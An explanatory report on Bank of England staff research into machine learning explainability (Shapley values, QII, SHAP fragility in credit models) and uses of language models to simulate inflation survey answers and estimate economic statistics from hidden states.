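# Bank of England staff research on machine learning explainability and AI in finance

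## What is this research, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Economists and data specialists at the Bank of England, the central bank of the United Kingdom, publish research under their own names, and this research is not Bank policy. Some of it concerns artificial intelligence, especially machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to data without a person writing out the rules. Staff have tested ways of explaining the models that lenders might use to judge borrowers, used language models to study inflation, and examined what high-speed traders do in the UK share market.

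### Two series and their disclaimers

The longer pieces appear as staff working papers, a numbered series of research in progress that the Bank publishes to invite comments. Each carries a notice about whose views it contains. According to the notice on Anesti, Hill and Joseph's *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (2026), the views are solely the authors' and do not represent those of the Bank or any of its committees. Older notices went further, such as the one on Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues' *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (2023), which said the paper should not be reported as the view of the Bank or of any member of its three policy committees. These are the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which is responsible for the stability of the financial system, and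 the Prudential Regulation Committee, which oversees the supervision of banks and insurers.

Bank staff publish shorter pieces on Bank Underground, a staff blog that opened on 19 June 2015. Its managing editor, Lewis (2015), explained in the launch post, *The Bank of England enters the blogosphere…*, that authors write as individuals and there is no "house view", so some posts will support the Bank's official position and others will depart from it. The trade publication Central Banking, in *BoE launches ‘Bank Underground’ research blog*, reported that the launch was part of a promise to give research staff more freedom, and that the Bank rebranded its working papers on the same day.

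Staff papers do not always represent the Bank's view, and staff can use them to criticise its publications. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that recent papers from regulators, including one from the Bank, had asked firms to make their models explainable without discussing how fragile the explanations might be.

"Staff" is also a loose term, because some of the researchers worked elsewhere. Three of that 2023 paper's nine authors worked at the Bank, five at University College London and one at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The 2019 paper on mortgage default, by Bracke and colleagues, had four authors, two of them at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. One of those two, Anupam Datta, had helped devise the method the paper applies, which is relevant when reading its assessment of that method.

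Policymakers' views are published separately from staff research. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), published that April, sets out the Financial Policy Committee's view of AI in the financial system. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to a European Central Bank forum that June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. The speech carries more authority than a working paper, but it gives a senior official's judgement about a risk and reports no experiment. Staff analysis feeds into policymaking, as Lewis noted in 2015, but a committee may decline to adopt a staff finding, and officials may worry about risks that staff have not yet measured.

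### Three strands of work

The oldest of the three strands concerns automated trading. In *High-frequency trading behaviour and its impact on market quality*, Benos and Sagade (2012) studied high-frequency trading (HFT) in UK shares. HFT is automated trading at very high speed by firms that usually hold their positions briefly. In *Interactions among high-frequency traders*, Benos, Brugler and colleagues (2015) asked whether such firms trade in step with one another. Kårvik, Noss and colleagues built a simulated market for *The deeds of speed* (2018) to study flash episodes, which are sudden, short-lived price swings. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, announced *Project Logos*, a simulation in which language models act as portfolio managers. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are partners in the project, which falls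 outside both staff series because it is a project of institutions.

Work on explaining models began in August 2019 with *Machine learning explainability in finance*, in which Bracke, Datta and colleagues applied an explanation method to a model of mortgage default. In September 2023, Kumar and colleagues followed with a study of deep learning models, which pass data through many layers of simple computing units. In *Explainability in machine learning*, published on Bank Underground in June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank's Model Review and Development Division questioned the whole family of methods that includes the one used in 2019.

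The remaining strand uses the same tools to study the economy. Andreas Joseph published work on drawing statistical conclusions from machine learning models in 2019, and again with Marcus Buckmann in 2022. More recent pieces use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *All shocks are different*, a November 2025 post on Bank Underground, measures the sentiment of documents topic by topic. In the June 2026 paper, Anesti and colleagues put questions from a household inflation survey to an LLM.

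### Why some models are black boxes

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict the chance that a borrower will stop repaying a mortgage. The model's inputs, such as the interest rate and the size of the loan, are called features. A linear model gives each feature one coefficient. If the coefficient on the interest rate is 0.4, an extra percentage point of interest adds 0.4 to every borrower's risk score, whatever their income or loan size. That coefficient fully describes how the model uses the interest rate. Anyone who knows it can also work out how a 10% rate would affect the score, even if no borrower in the data paid that much.

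A machine learning model's predictions can curve or jump as an input changes. This lets the model fit a complicated reality more closely, but it means no single number describes the input's effect. In a Bank Underground post about the 2019 paper, Jung and Bracke plotted borrowers' interest rates against the influence of those rates on predicted default risk. The linear model produced a straight line, while the machine learning model produced a muddle of dots going up and down. Because there is no line to extend, somebody has to run the machine learning model with an interest rate of 10% to find out what it predicts at that rate.

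A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose workings are too complex to follow. Kumar and colleagues note that the link between a deep learning model's inputs and its predictions remains obscure even to someone who can inspect its whole structure and every parameter. They call the simpler alternatives "glass-box" models.

Feature attribution is a smaller task than explaining how a model works. It divides one prediction among the features, giving each a number that is positive if the feature pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed it down. Averaging the sizes of these numbers over thousands of borrowers shows how much each feature affects the model's predictions overall. The numbers describe the model's predictions, and using them to explain why people default requires further assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026),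 a survey of these methods, identifies confusion between the two as a major source of misreading. Its larger claim is that every attribution method relies on assumptions. The Shapley value, which much of the Bank's work uses, shows why.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together. Researchers later applied the rule to models by treating the features as the players and the prediction as the sum to divide. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used the rule to develop a method called SHAP, and the name now refers to a widely used family of attribution methods.

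The idea is to start from a baseline prediction and add the features one at a time, noting how far each one moves the prediction when it arrives. The answer depends on the order of arrival, so the rule takes the average over every possible order. In the notation of Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, slightly simplified, the Shapley value of feature i is

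φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features and M! is the number of orders in which they can arrive. The sum runs over all those orders. S is the set of features that arrive before i in a given order, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are present.

An example with two features illustrates the method. A model predicts a 2% default risk for a baseline borrower. A high loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's price) alone raises the predicted risk to 4%, a high interest rate alone raises it to 3%, and both together raise it to 8%. The task is to divide the 6-percentage-point rise between the two features.

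| Order of arrival | Credit to the ratio | Credit to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, then rate | 4 − 2 = 2 points | 8 − 4 = 4 points |
| Rate, then ratio | 8 − 3 = 5 points | 3 − 2 = 1 point |
| Average | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

The two credits sum to the full 6 points. On their own, the two features add 2 points and 1 point. The other 3 points arise only when a borrower has both, and the Shapley value splits them equally, giving credits of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The equal split is a convention, though a defensible one. Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the total, a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, players who contribute equally get equal credit, and when two games are added together, each player's credit is the sum of their credits in the separate games.

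Two features can be ordered in only two ways, but ten can be ordered in more than 3.6 million. Practical methods therefore produce an estimate, either by sampling some of the orders or by using shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The mortgage example gave a prediction for a high loan-to-value ratio "on its own", but a model that expects two numbers cannot run on one. Researchers have to fill in the missing number, and the formula does not specify how.

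Interventional attribution fills the slot with values from the whole population of borrowers, regardless of the feature values already present. This deliberately breaks any link between features. Conditional attribution, which Chen and colleagues call observational, fills the slot only with values that tend to occur alongside those already present. The two methods agree when the features are independent, but otherwise they generally give different Shapley values for the same model and borrower.

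A small example shows the gap exactly. Two features jointly follow a normal distribution, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. In the case to be explained, both features equal 1, so the prediction is 1, compared with a baseline of 0.

| Features present | Prediction, interventional | Prediction, conditional |
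|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only in the row where just the second feature is present. Under the interventional rule, the first feature takes its population average, 0, regardless of the second feature's value. Under the conditional rule, a second feature equal to 1 raises the expected value of the first to 0.5, because the two are correlated. Averaging over the two orders, interventional attribution gives the first feature (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the second 0. Conditional attribution gives the first (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and the second (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, so a quarter of the credit goes to a feature that the model never uses. With a correlation close to 1, that share would approach half.

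Both results are valid. Chen and colleagues argue that they answer different questions, and that an analyst has to choose between being true to the model and being true to the data. Interventional credits show which inputs this particular model responds to. Conditional credits reflect what each feature indicates about the prediction, given how features vary together in the real world.

Their example for the first question is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a linear model of default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and reset up to ten features in turn to the average. Predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature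 is reset to its average, so the test illustrates the definition more than it supports it. The test also ignores the fact that a smaller loan would reduce the applicant's monthly repayment.

In the second, more informative example, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, so that they knew the right answer. They then fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But interventional values did about as well with a model that spreads weight across correlated genes, and that model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation had taken six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the world may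 therefore do better to change the model than the method used to explain it.

Interventional attribution runs the model on combinations of features that hardly ever occur, such as a very large loan with a tiny monthly repayment, where its predictions may mean little. Conditional attribution needs a second model of how all the features depend on one another, which Cickovic and Serafino judge very difficult to scale. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both problems as serious, and records a dispute over whether a feature outside the model's formula should ever receive credit. It probably shouldn't if a lender is checking its own code, but perhaps it should if someone is looking for discrimination. A model without gender among its inputs can still treat women differently through features that correlate with gender, and an interventional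 method will always give gender a credit of zero.

Users do not always know which version they are using. Chen and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as the conditional version but in practice approximated it with the interventional one. Chen and colleagues also class Quantitative Input Influence, the method used in the 2019 mortgage paper, as interventional.

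## How can a model of mortgage default be explained, and can the explanation be trusted?

Bracke and colleagues used Quantitative Input Influence (QII) to explain a machine learning model that predicts mortgage defaults. They fitted the model to data on about 6 million UK mortgages and compared it with a simpler linear model. Jung and Bracke noted that some financial institutions had avoided machine learning for certain uses because its results were hard to explain.

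### How QII works

QII requires only the data that the model runs on and the ability to feed in any inputs and see the outputs, so an analyst never has to look inside the model. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) introduced the method with the example of a moving company that uses software to choose whom to hire. In the example, men can lift more than women on average, so gender and lifting ability are correlated, and the software approves only 20% of the women. To find out whether it uses gender, the analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value and runs the software again. The number of women approved does not change. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%. The software is therefore using lifting ability rather than gender, which an employer may be able to defend in court as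 a business necessity.

In symbols, the influence of feature i is

influence(i) = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with feature i replaced at random)

Q is the quantity the analyst wants to understand. It can be one borrower's predicted risk, the average predicted risk for a group, or the difference in predicted risk between two groups.

Changing one feature at a time can miss the influence of features that act together. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a high loan-to-value ratio or a high interest rate, and a borrower has both. Replacing either one alone still leaves a refusal, so neither appears to have any influence, even though together they decide the outcome. Datta and colleagues therefore also replace whole sets of features, and average each feature's added effect into a Shapley value. Both steps take a lot of computing, as *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence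 Measures for Classification* (2017) points out.

For mortgages, the result is a list of influences for each loan. Bracke and colleagues found that these lists varied significantly between groups of loans, so a single average would have hidden much of this variation. They used clustering, which groups similar cases, to produce separate explanations for different kinds of loan. They also ran simulations on data they had not used to train or test the model.

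### Five questions about one model

In their blog post, Jung and Bracke argue that no single explanation suits everyone, and they distinguish five kinds.

| Question | Who might ask it | How to answer it for mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model make this prediction? | A customer | Take the influences for that one loan |
| What drives its predictions in general? | A manager at the lender | Average the influences over thousands of loans |
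| How does it differ from a simpler model? | A manager considering new software | Compare the averages for the two models |
| How does it use a particular feature? | A manager or a regulator | Plot the feature's value against its influence, loan by loan |
| What will it do in new conditions? | Anyone who will rely on it later | Run it on data unlike the training data |

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, and its *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019) imagines a customer asking both why a lender refused them a mortgage and what they could do to improve their chances. QII is much better suited to answering the first question. Jung and Bracke give the example of a customer whose high house price drove the decision. QII tests the effect of the price by changing it and leaving the customer's other details alone, but a customer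 who bought a cheaper house would probably also borrow less and repay less each month, so the model's prediction for them could be quite different.

### What drove the mortgage predictions

Bracke and colleagues name the loan-to-value ratio and the current interest rate among the key drivers of default, and note that earlier research in economics and finance had identified the same factors. In the averages that Jung and Bracke published, the age of the mortgage ranked first among the drivers in both the linear model and the machine learning model. The two models had very similar drivers, and the interest rate was one of the few exceptions.

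The agreement with earlier research is only mildly reassuring, because an analyst who sees loan-to-value at the top of a list will tend to accept the list, whether or not the rest of it is right. Agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a flaw in the data or in the attribution method could affect both. Finally, a driver of predictions need not be a cause of default. The age of a mortgage, for example, stands in for other things, such as how much of the loan the borrower has paid off.

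Two models can also rank the drivers of default in the same order and still treat borrowers differently. In Jung and Bracke's interest-rate plots, one model produces a straight line and the other a scatter of dots, a difference that doesn't appear in a ranking. A manager who looked only at the ranking might conclude that the new model differed from the old one only in being more accurate.

Jung and Bracke mainly warn that the model has to be tested explicitly under new conditions. Even then, a simulation at a 10% interest rate shows what the model would predict, but not whether the prediction is right. Bracke and colleagues concluded that "notable model uncertainties do remain".

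### The 2026 experiment

Nobody knows the true importance of each feature in real mortgage data, so the 2019 explanation cannot be checked against it. Cickovic and Serafino therefore generated two synthetic datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance. The features were independent in the first dataset and correlated in the second, mostly weakly. The median absolute correlation in the second was about 0.20, which Cickovic and Serafino consider typical of credit and economic data.

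They fitted four kinds of model to each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), gradient boosting (trees built in sequence, each correcting the last) and a neural network. They then applied four explanation methods:

- SHAP estimates Shapley values, as QII does.
- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions in the neighbourhood of one case, and reads off the simple model's weights.
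- A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as the analyst sets one feature to a series of values for every row.
- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

Cickovic and Serafino repeated the exercise 500 times and compared each method's ranking of the top ten features with the true ranking. They measured agreement using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

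With independent features, every method scored close to 1. With correlated features, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. Two rankings of ten features score 0.82 if the top feature in one is sixth in the other and the rest are in the same order. If it is tenth, they score 0.45. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no importance rose into the top ten. Analysts usually have only one dataset, so they cannot average results over 500.

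### The model's error or the explanation's?

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attribution methods obscure the real drivers of a model's behaviour. But they judge the methods against the weights that generated the data, which a fitted model may not have learned. If a random forest relies partly on a feature that only correlates with a true driver, an accurate explanation of the forest should give that feature some credit, but it will score worse on their benchmark as a result. The same problem arose in Chen and colleagues' leukaemia example.

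Suppose a feature in the linear regression has a fitted coefficient of b. The interventional version of SHAP assigns the feature b times its distance from its average. The slope of its partial dependence plot is b, and LIME should recover roughly b. Shuffling the feature raises the average squared error by 2b² times the feature's variance. So if all the features are on the same scale, all four methods rank them by the size of b, however strongly they are correlated. A wrong ranking would have to come from wrong coefficients, differences of scale or the method's implementation.

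Wrong coefficients are unlikely with this much data. If the noise and the features each have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in a coefficient estimated from 50,000 rows is about 0.0045 when the features are independent. If the other features explain 90% of a feature's variation, the error in its coefficient is about 0.014. Linear regression should have put the true weights in the right order unless they were very close together or the noise was large.

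The other three models are harder to judge. Some of their low scores probably reflect what the models learned, while others probably come from a fault in the explanation methods, which test the models on unrealistic combinations of features. Cickovic and Serafino could separate these causes by checking the explanations against each fitted model's behaviour, starting with the regression's coefficients. Without that check, their experiment is strong evidence against reading an attribution as a list of what matters in the world, but much weaker evidence that the attribution misdescribes the model.

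Separate evidence suggests that the explanation methods are part of the problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A badly fitted model cannot account for this disagreement, because every method was explaining the same model. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which method is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers, so one of the six need not be right.

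### Two earlier tests

Other researchers had already found that similar models could have very different explanations. In their 2023 working paper, Kumar and colleagues trained many neural networks on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, varying settings such as the size of the network and the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the network's starting point. The networks were about equally accurate, but the importance SHAP assigned to each feature varied widely between them. The customer's most recent repayment status was the most important feature in 34% of the networks and the least important in another 34%. In about a tenth, the most important feature was the customer's sex. Logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, gave stable explanations.

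Kumar and colleagues worried that a developer could train several such models and submit the one whose explanation would most please the firm's risk managers. That concern is sound, but their data may exaggerate the instability. About 78% of the customers were good credit risks, so calling everyone a good risk would have been about as accurate as using the networks, which were right 78% to 80% of the time. Models that have learned so little may have no stable pattern to explain. The researchers acknowledged that SHAP is itself an approximation and could be causing some of the variation.

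A test by Alonso Robisco and Carbo, economists at the Banco de España, had more favourable results. They summarised it in a note for SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance. They too generated artificial credit data with a known ranking of features, and compared SHAP with permutation importance. Their worked example had 100,000 loans, 40 features and a default rate of 3%. The average correlation was 0.1, rising to 0.4 among the ten most important features. They used XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, which predicted default well. SHAP correctly identified the most important feature but put the second in third place and the third in eighth.

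Across 250 artificial datasets, Alonso Robisco and Carbo found SHAP better than permutation importance at identifying the relevant features, particularly with XGBoost, though results varied with the data and the model. They judged the accuracy of both methods "reasonably high" given the difficulty of the task, and cautioned that very high correlations would need a different set-up. Their verdict differs from Cickovic and Serafino's partly because the two pairs tolerate different amounts of error. If a feature falls from third to eighth, Cickovic and Serafino describe this kind of error as misleading. Alonso Robisco and Carbo's ranking of features is also less certain than it sounds, because they built it by adding up four defects in each feature, including random noise and missing values, as if a given amount of each did equal harm.

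### What carries over to the mortgage model

Cickovic and Serafino tested neither QII nor the mortgage model, so their scores do not apply to the 2019 results. The underlying problem still applies, because QII is an interventional method and mortgage features are certainly correlated. For instance, lenders tend to charge higher rates on loans with high loan-to-value ratios, so two of the drivers that Bracke and colleagues highlighted are correlated. QII must therefore have run their model on some very unusual borrowers.

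How much this matters depends on the claim. Datta and colleagues broke the correlations on purpose to find out which inputs a system uses, and the 2026 experiment does little to weaken that reasoning. QII is a reasonable way to support the claim that the mortgage model relies heavily on the interest rate. The claim that interest rates are a key driver of mortgage defaults goes further and needs evidence from outside the model.

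The same distinction applies to discrimination. Cickovic and Serafino open with the Apple Card, a credit card whose issuer appeared in 2019 to give women lower limits than similar men, although gender was not an input. They write that attribution methods struggle to explain such an outcome. This is true of ordinary attribution methods, which assign nothing to gender, but Datta and colleagues had already proposed a way to investigate such cases. The analyst sets Q to the gap in approval rates between men and women, then randomly replaces each feature's values to see which features produce the gap. This works only if the analyst has data on applicants' gender, even though the model does not use it.

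### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy Cickovic and Serafino discuss is to group correlated features, into categories such as credit behaviour or demographics, and explain the model group by group. This avoids much of the disagreement over how to divide attribution between correlated features. In the earlier example of two correlated features, interventional and conditional attribution give each feature a different share, but the pair's total is exactly 1 under both methods. The drawback is lost detail. A customer who learns that "affordability" led to a refusal does not know whether to look for a lower rate or a smaller loan. Defining the groups is also difficult when a model has many correlated features, and Cickovic and Serafino say it can become a research task in its own right.

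Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic borrowers, but it is hard to scale and might do badly on the 2026 test. In the linear models that *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) works through, each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature when the inputs are independent, but also depends on other features when the inputs are correlated. As in the earlier example, a feature with a true weight of zero can then receive credit even if the model is perfect, which Cickovic and Serafino would count as a mistake.

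Causal SHAP requires a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, which most machine learning projects do not have. *Using causal inference for explainability enhancement in the financial sector* (Mirchandani and Blaxland, 2024) describes a case where Bank staff could build one. Supervisors receive regulatory returns from banks and insurers and have to work out why a figure has suddenly jumped. Fixed formulas connect many of the figures, so staff could draw the arrows from the formulas. They then used software to estimate how much each figure contributed to a change in another.

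In one test, Mirchandani and Blaxland examined an abnormal value of the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's liquid assets by the cash it would expect to lose over 30 days of stress. The software attributed the anomaly mainly to the liquid assets. This is useful to a busy supervisor, but the problem is fairly easy because the ratio has only two parts. They also fitted ordinary machine learning models and calculated SHAP values. The features most correlated with the target had the highest values, whether or not they had a causal link to it.

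Mirchandani and Blaxland warn that a wrong causal graph produces misleading conclusions, and that analysts can try to refute a causal result but can never prove it. Both problems would be worse for mortgages. No formula connects a borrower's income, house price and interest rate to the decision to stop paying, so somebody would have to use judgement to draw the graph's arrows.

Cickovic and Serafino finally suggest relying less on attribution and asking structured "what if" questions, changing the inputs and observing the output. QII already does this crudely, one random replacement at a time. A more careful version would change related features together. To test a mortgage model's response to a rise in interest rates of three percentage points, an analyst would also recalculate each borrower's monthly repayment, which is simple arithmetic, and perhaps lower house prices, which requires a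 forecast. This method shows how the model behaves only in the scenarios the analyst thinks to test.

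## What have staff learned from using machine learning and language models to study the economy?

Bank staff soon applied Shapley values to whole economies as well as to borrowers. In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (2020), Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues fitted early-warning models to data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. The machine learning models mostly beat logistic regression at predicting crises in data not used to fit them. In a 2021 version, Bluwstein and colleagues identified credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates) as the most important predictors. A flat or inverted curve was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast, a combination that a plain linear model would miss. Economic variables are correlated, so the doubts about attribution in the mortgage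 model apply here too. Crises are also rare, and a pattern that held under the gold standard may not hold now.

### Putting a household survey to a language model

The Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey asks UK households every quarter how much prices have risen over the past year and how much they expect prices to rise in future. Anesti and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. For each real respondent, they prompted the model to pretend to be someone of the same age, gender, income, education, social class, housing, region and work status.

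The prompt then gave recent news about prices. For February 2023, it listed annual inflation of 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and 5% for other goods. The model had to choose from a list of ranges, from a fall in prices to a rise of more than 15%. Language models can favour an option because of its place in a list, so the researchers shuffled the ranges for each respondent.

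The researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data stop in September 2021, before the surge that took UK inflation above 9%. A newer model might answer "9%" because its training text described the surge, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo's only information about it came from the prompt. The design is a quasi-experiment because OpenAI set the cut-off date for reasons unrelated to the study.

They could also question the same respondent with and without the price news, which is impossible with people. The news raised the average answer for inflation over the past year by 7.6 percentage points, from 3.2% to 10.8%. The 3.2% average is also better evidence that the model didn't know about the surge than its own statements about what it knew.

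### How close the answers came

Those averages come from runs at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and zero makes them as predictable as possible. Anesti and colleagues tried seven temperatures on the November 2022 survey and found that 1.5 matched households best. They then tested the model on the February 2023 survey.

| Average answer, February 2023 | Households | Model, temperature 0 | Model, temperature 1.5 |
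|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year | 8.6% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Inflation one year ahead | 5.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Inflation two years ahead | 3.8% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Inflation five years ahead | 3.9% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

At the higher temperature, the model's answers for inflation over the past year came close to both households' answers and the official figure, which was 9.2% in February 2023. The model matched households less well further ahead, when they expected inflation to fall back to about 4% but its answers stayed above 5%. This gap matters because central banks care a great deal about whether people expect inflation to return to target in the long run.

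Even the good match for the past year is weaker than it looks. The price news in November 2022 was much like the news in February 2023, so the second survey was not a very demanding test of a setting tuned on the first. The higher temperature also improved the match in an odd way, by making some simulated people answer that prices had not risen at all, even though their prompts had just given food inflation as 17%. When the researchers used long-run average inflation rates in the prompts, a higher temperature only moved answers into neighbouring ranges, as it should.

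Comparisons between groups gave mixed results. At temperature zero, simulated mortgage holders put inflation 1.3 points lower than simulated council tenants did. That gap was closer to the official data, which show that mortgage holders experienced inflation about 1.5 points lower, than to the survey, where their answers were only 0.1 points lower.

Real respondents aged 55 to 64 put inflation 5 points higher than those aged 16 to 24, but the model's answers for the older group were 0.4 points lower than for the younger group. Simulated women gave answers 0.7 points higher than simulated men, although real women and men in this survey barely differed. Surveys in most countries find that women report higher inflation, so the model may have reproduced that general pattern from its training text.

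At the individual level, people's answers had almost no correlation with the corresponding simulated answers (0.03 at temperature zero and −0.01 at 1.5). Anesti and colleagues suggest that the prompts held too little information about each person, but that can only be part of the reason. In their regression, the personal traits given in the prompts explain about 11% of the variation in households' answers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33. The prompts therefore contained useful information, above all about age, that the model's answers did not reflect in the way people's answers did.

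### Dividing an answer among pieces of news

To find out which price news drove the answers, Anesti and colleagues treated each piece of news as a feature and calculated Shapley values. Deciding what it means for a feature to be absent is easier here than with mortgages, because the researchers write the prompt. They set an absent item's inflation rate to zero. They also combined food with restaurants, which left three features and eight possible prompts. The credit for energy is

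φ(E) = ⅓[v(E) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(F,E) − v(F)] + ⅙[v(E,O) − v(O)] + ⅓[v(F,E,O) − v(F,O)]

F stands for food and restaurants, E for energy and O for everything else. v is the answer when only the listed items have their February 2023 values. Energy comes first in two of the six possible orders, last in two, second after F in one and second after O in one. The weights are these counts divided by six.

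The table shows each item's credit next to its approximate contribution to official inflation, which is the item's share of the consumer basket multiplied by its inflation rate.

| Price news | Credit in the model's answers | Contribution to official inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 6.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Energy | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Everything else | 1.8 points | 3.9 points |

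The credits add up to 10.7 points, close to the average answer of 10.8%. (The paper prints the total as 11.73, apparently an arithmetic error.) Energy's credit is larger than the 1.7 points that high energy inflation added when the other prices were at ordinary levels, so high energy inflation raised the answers more when food inflation was also high.

People also give food too much weight when judging inflation. In survey data up to 2021, a one-point increase in food and restaurant inflation was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in households' average perception of inflation, although these items make up only 17% of the basket. The model's answers rose by about 0.7 points, more than twice as much. The comparison can't safely be extended beyond food, because the household estimate for everything else ranges from 0.11 to 0.67 depending on the years chosen.

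The model behaved more strangely when the researchers changed one price at a time. "Everything else" makes up 79% of the basket, and its inflation rate averaged 1.7% between 1989 and September 2021. Yet the model's answers hardly changed as that rate went from zero to 2%, and they rose roughly in proportion only above 2%. At very high rates of food inflation, a further increase did not always raise the answer. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model has no consistent internal account of consumer prices, a problem that was not apparent from the February averages alone.

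### Why a newer model might do worse

The researchers also asked later GPT models the question about past inflation, this time without giving them any price news. The average answer was about 3 percentage points higher for each year later a model was released. Some of the affected models had the same official cut-off of September 2021. Anesti and colleagues suspect that later fine-tuning, in which companies adjust a model using people's reactions to its answers, exposed the models to information about the surge. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training to check this, but a stated cut-off date does not rule out leaked knowledge.

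They tried six models with freely available weights and suitable cut-offs, the largest with 30 billion parameters. All six performed poorly, and some selected several options or gave ones that weren't listed. A single space after "Answer:" in the prompt affected one model's response.

The findings therefore cover only one version of one model from 2023. Today's models are far more capable and may imitate households better, but testing them on the 2022 surge wouldn't settle this because their training data includes it. A fair test of a current model needs a shock that happened after its training ended.

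A researcher who has real answers from some people can use them to correct the simulated ones. In *Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan show how to do this in linear regression, and find that the corrected outputs often give more precise estimates than the real data alone. The gain depends on how closely the simulated answers correlate with the real ones. With a correlation of 0.03, the simulated answers could reduce the variance of an estimated average by only about 0.1%, so the Bank would do nearly as well using the real answers alone.

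### Estimating statistics from hidden states

Another group of staff wanted to make use of memorised data, which had been a threat to the inflation study. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, before it produces any text. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) asked in *Revealing economic facts* whether these numbers contain better estimates of economic statistics than the model's written answers do.

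Their main model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They gave it an unfinished sentence such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the hidden state at the last word, taken from the 25th of the model's 32 layers. This is a list of 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. They then fitted a linear model to places where they already had the right figure:

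estimate = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

With so many weights, ordinary regression could fit the known places perfectly but fail on new ones, so the researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They did not change the language model itself.

The data covered 3,142 US counties, 374 UK districts, 401 German districts, 244 European regions and 1,986 listed US companies. To make the test harder, Buckmann and colleagues fitted the regression on counties in some US states and predicted counties in others, and did the same with regional groups elsewhere. They scored the estimates by their Spearman rank correlation with the true values. Selected results from the May 2025 version of the paper show the range.

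| Statistic | Hidden states | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Average house price, UK districts | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people, German districts | 0.64 | 0.11 |
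| Total assets, US companies | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US companies | 0.28 | 0.39 |

For familiar statistics, the model's written answers and the estimates from its hidden states did about equally well. The written answers gave the exact population of many large counties, presumably from memory. For obscure statistics, the written answers clustered on a few values, and the hidden-state estimates did much better. Across the US counties and companies, the hidden-state estimates had an average advantage of 0.16 for both the 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter version.

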